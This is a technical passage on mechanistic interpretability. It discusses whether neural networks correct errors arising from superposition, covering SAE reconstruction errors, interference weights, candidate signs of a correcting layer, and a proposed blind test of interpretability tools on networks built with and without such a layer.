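An SAE's reconstruction never matches the original activation exactly. When researchers put the reconstruction back into the model, error correction could hide the mismatch or make it worse. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length 1 changes a feature's reading by about 0.04, which is small enough for a threshold to remove. If the reconstruction instead omitted one feature of length 1, the error would be the same size, but that feature would be lost completely.

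The evidence so far suggests that models do not remove all of the error. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test that replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million directions. The model's predictions were then no better than after 10% of its training. Giglemiani and colleagues found that artificial combinations of SAE directions have weaker plateaus, which also suggests that a reconstruction may fall outside the region where the model is robust. However, Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE errors in GPT-2 did not affect predictions unusually strongly compared with their improved baseline. These results do not establish whether correction removes part of the error. To find out, researchers could compare SAE errors with other errors of the same length and see which shrink in later layers.

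Hänni and colleagues also suggest changing the SAE itself. Instead of a ReLU, whose negative bias also lowers large readings, they propose a filter that sets readings between −ε and ε to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They cite, as suggestive evidence, two 2024 projects in which SAEs with a one-sided version of this filter did better than standard ones.

### Weights and interference

Some tools analyze the weights directly instead of running the model. If a layer writes one feature along direction w and a later layer reads another along u, the connection between the two features has strength u·w, called a virtual weight. Two unrelated features also have a nonzero virtual weight if their directions overlap. Olah and colleagues call these unintended connections interference weights.

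Interference weights can be defined in two main ways. The first compares the actual weights with those of an ideal network that has no superposition. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it alone leaves the model's loss the same or lower. Applying either definition to a whole large model takes too much computation, because 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Ignoring small weights doesn't solve this, because real and interference weights overlap in size.

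*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found clear cases of such weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions" as the next token, but "INutions" never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only increase the loss. Its effect on the output was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because contributions from other paths outweighed it.

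Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective 70% of the model's 331 million virtual weights, which raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error). The remaining circuit was still complex, since nearly half of the weights they sampled lowered the loss on average. They suspect that a better set of features would give a sparser description.

In a deep network, correction would make some large virtual weights irrelevant, because a threshold would remove whatever they carry. It would also make useful weights look irrelevant. In the rounding layer, each feature's reading is an average over about 500 neurons, so cutting the feature's connection to one neuron changes the reading by only 0.002. A test that removes one weight at a time could classify all 500 connections as interference, even though removing them all would make the feature disappear.

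### Signs of a correcting layer

The table lists five possible signs of correction. None is conclusive, because each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Control | Innocent explanation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same message, smaller readout error | A layer of the same size with shuffled weights | The layer adds new evidence about the feature | Inference |
| Staircase response | The same test on artificial activations | Any function that levels off has a flat stretch | Nonlinear response published by Hänni and colleagues; second step inferred |
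| Contraction that spares feature directions | Differences between unrelated texts, at the same length | A return to familiar activations, or thresholds without superposition | Published by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
| Neurons that track the error and not the message | Unusual inputs with no added error | The neurons respond to anything unusual | Inference |
| Few neurons per circuit | A network with enough neurons to keep its circuits separate | The task or the training method favours sparse weights | Published prediction from the theory of circuits in superposition |

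Researchers would measure the readout error by fitting a readout for the same feature before and after the layer, then comparing the spread of the readings with the gap between "absent" and "present". If the spread falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the gap falls from 1 to 0.5, the layer has only shrunk everything. If the gap stays at 1, the reading is more reliable. Adding a known error to the layer's input would help to distinguish error correction from new evidence about the feature. Researchers should test absent and present features separately, because a negative bias removes noise only from the absent ones.

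They should also count the inputs with any error. Li and colleagues show that a layer can have an average error rate below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs. For example, a million features form 500 billion pairs, so getting one AND wrong on every input gives an average error rate of only 2 × 10⁻¹².

To look for a staircase, researchers would strengthen one feature in small steps and measure it after the layer. A single threshold produces a flat stretch and then a rise. Full restoration adds a second flat stretch after the rise, at the level for "present". Researchers would plot a separate curve for each input, because averaging over inputs with different thresholds turns sharp steps into a smooth ramp. They should measure activations rather than output probabilities, which level off near 0 and 1 even without restoration.

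To test for contraction, researchers would compare how much disturbances of equal length shrink along candidate features and along other directions. The disturbances must exceed the threshold, because below it a correcting layer removes errors along feature directions too, so measurements based on gradients would miss the difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's finding that the exponent p exceeds 2 for candidate features is the closest evidence from language models. Single prompts can still be unreliable. In their example with wealth and gender, a feature direction had a stronger effect than random ones on most prompts at every angle, but at some angles the majority may have been as small as 63%.

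Neurons that track the error would resemble a syndrome in coding theory. If a bit is stored in three copies and at most one is wrong, checking whether copy 1 matches copy 2 and whether copy 2 matches copy 3 shows which copy, if any, is wrong. The results of these checks are the same whether the stored bit is 0 or 1. A correcting layer in a transformer might behave similarly because it adds its output to the residual stream, so readings of 0.14 and 1.14 both need a correction of −0.14. Researchers could add the same errors to many inputs and test whether a neuron's activation predicts the error or the message. Finding no neurons that track the error would not rule out correction, since the constructed rounding layer works without them.

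Researchers would have to exclude the interference weights before counting the neurons a circuit uses, because these weights can make every circuit seem connected to every neuron. Counts from parameter decomposition are weak evidence of how many neurons a circuit uses. VPD uses about 205 of its 10,000 parts per token, but its training penalises using more.

### A blind test with known answers

Researchers could test the tools on networks already known to have or lack error correction. One team would build pairs of networks that perform the same task equally well, with a correcting layer in only one network of each pair. A second team, not told which networks have the layer, would use the tools to try to find it. This design is a proposal based on weaknesses in the existing evidence.

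Some of the networks without error correction should contain other mechanisms that could be mistaken for it. One could have a layer that shrinks all signals equally, another could have a layer that deletes results after they are used, and a third could hold several copies of a feature without ever comparing them. All the networks should be the same size, with their neurons in random order, so that the layout doesn't reveal which ones correct errors. The rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues would have to be impractically wide to correct features in superposition, so a small test could instead use the denoising network that Dmitry Vaintrob published in January 2026. The version that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested uses 1,024 neurons for at least 4,096 features.

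The second team would say which networks correct errors, locate the layer responsible and predict the effect of removing it. Removing a real correcting layer should do little harm when the signals are clean, but much more when they contain errors. If the team guessed whether each of 20 networks corrects errors, it would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A later round should use trained networks, because gradient descent may produce less orderly weights than a designer would.

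Published work covers parts of this design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested their exponent on the denoising network, but did not compare it with a matched network without correction. Olah and colleagues compared four methods of finding interference weights that take little compute with the loss-based definition in toy models. Borobia and colleagues measured how the disputed compressed-computation models make their features readable.

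Parameter decomposition has also been tested on networks with known mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used a toy network that stores 40 features in 10 dimensions and has an extra layer that leaves its input unchanged. The method recovered the expected 40 parts for the features and 10 for the extra layer, while an older decomposition method failed. The two methods also disagreed about the output weights of the compressed-computation model, whose true mechanisms were uncertain.

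Neither network contains a correcting layer. Shi and colleagues point out that parameter decomposition has not yet been tested against a known interference component. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes plans to test these methods on its reverse-engineered network, but that network also lacks a correcting layer.

A blind test could also check a prediction about VPD. The correcting layer should seem unnecessary if researchers switch off everything outside a small circuit, but important if they allow any combination of the other parts to stay on.

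### Whether correction helps interpretation

Error correction could make a network easier to understand. If features return to 0 or 1 after each computation, researchers don't have to interpret values like 0.14, and they can describe each layer as if its inputs were exact. They could also ignore many interference weights on ordinary inputs. Olah and colleagues think such weights probably matter much less for alignment than real ones, but they are not fully convinced. Attackers might still exploit interference weights by pushing activations past the correction thresholds.

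Correction could also make the network harder to understand, because it adds parts with no meaning for the task. In the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues, half the layers only repair errors, and each repair writes the features in a new random code. A researcher who looked for a concept behind each neuron in these layers would find none. Neurons that respond to errors would be just as puzzling, and an SAE might list them as features.

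Within the same network, correction can make it easier to read which features are present but harder to trace how the network computes them. Tracing would be easier if researchers could recognise a correcting layer, because they could then describe millions of connections as simply rounding each feature. This simplification works only for features with discrete values.
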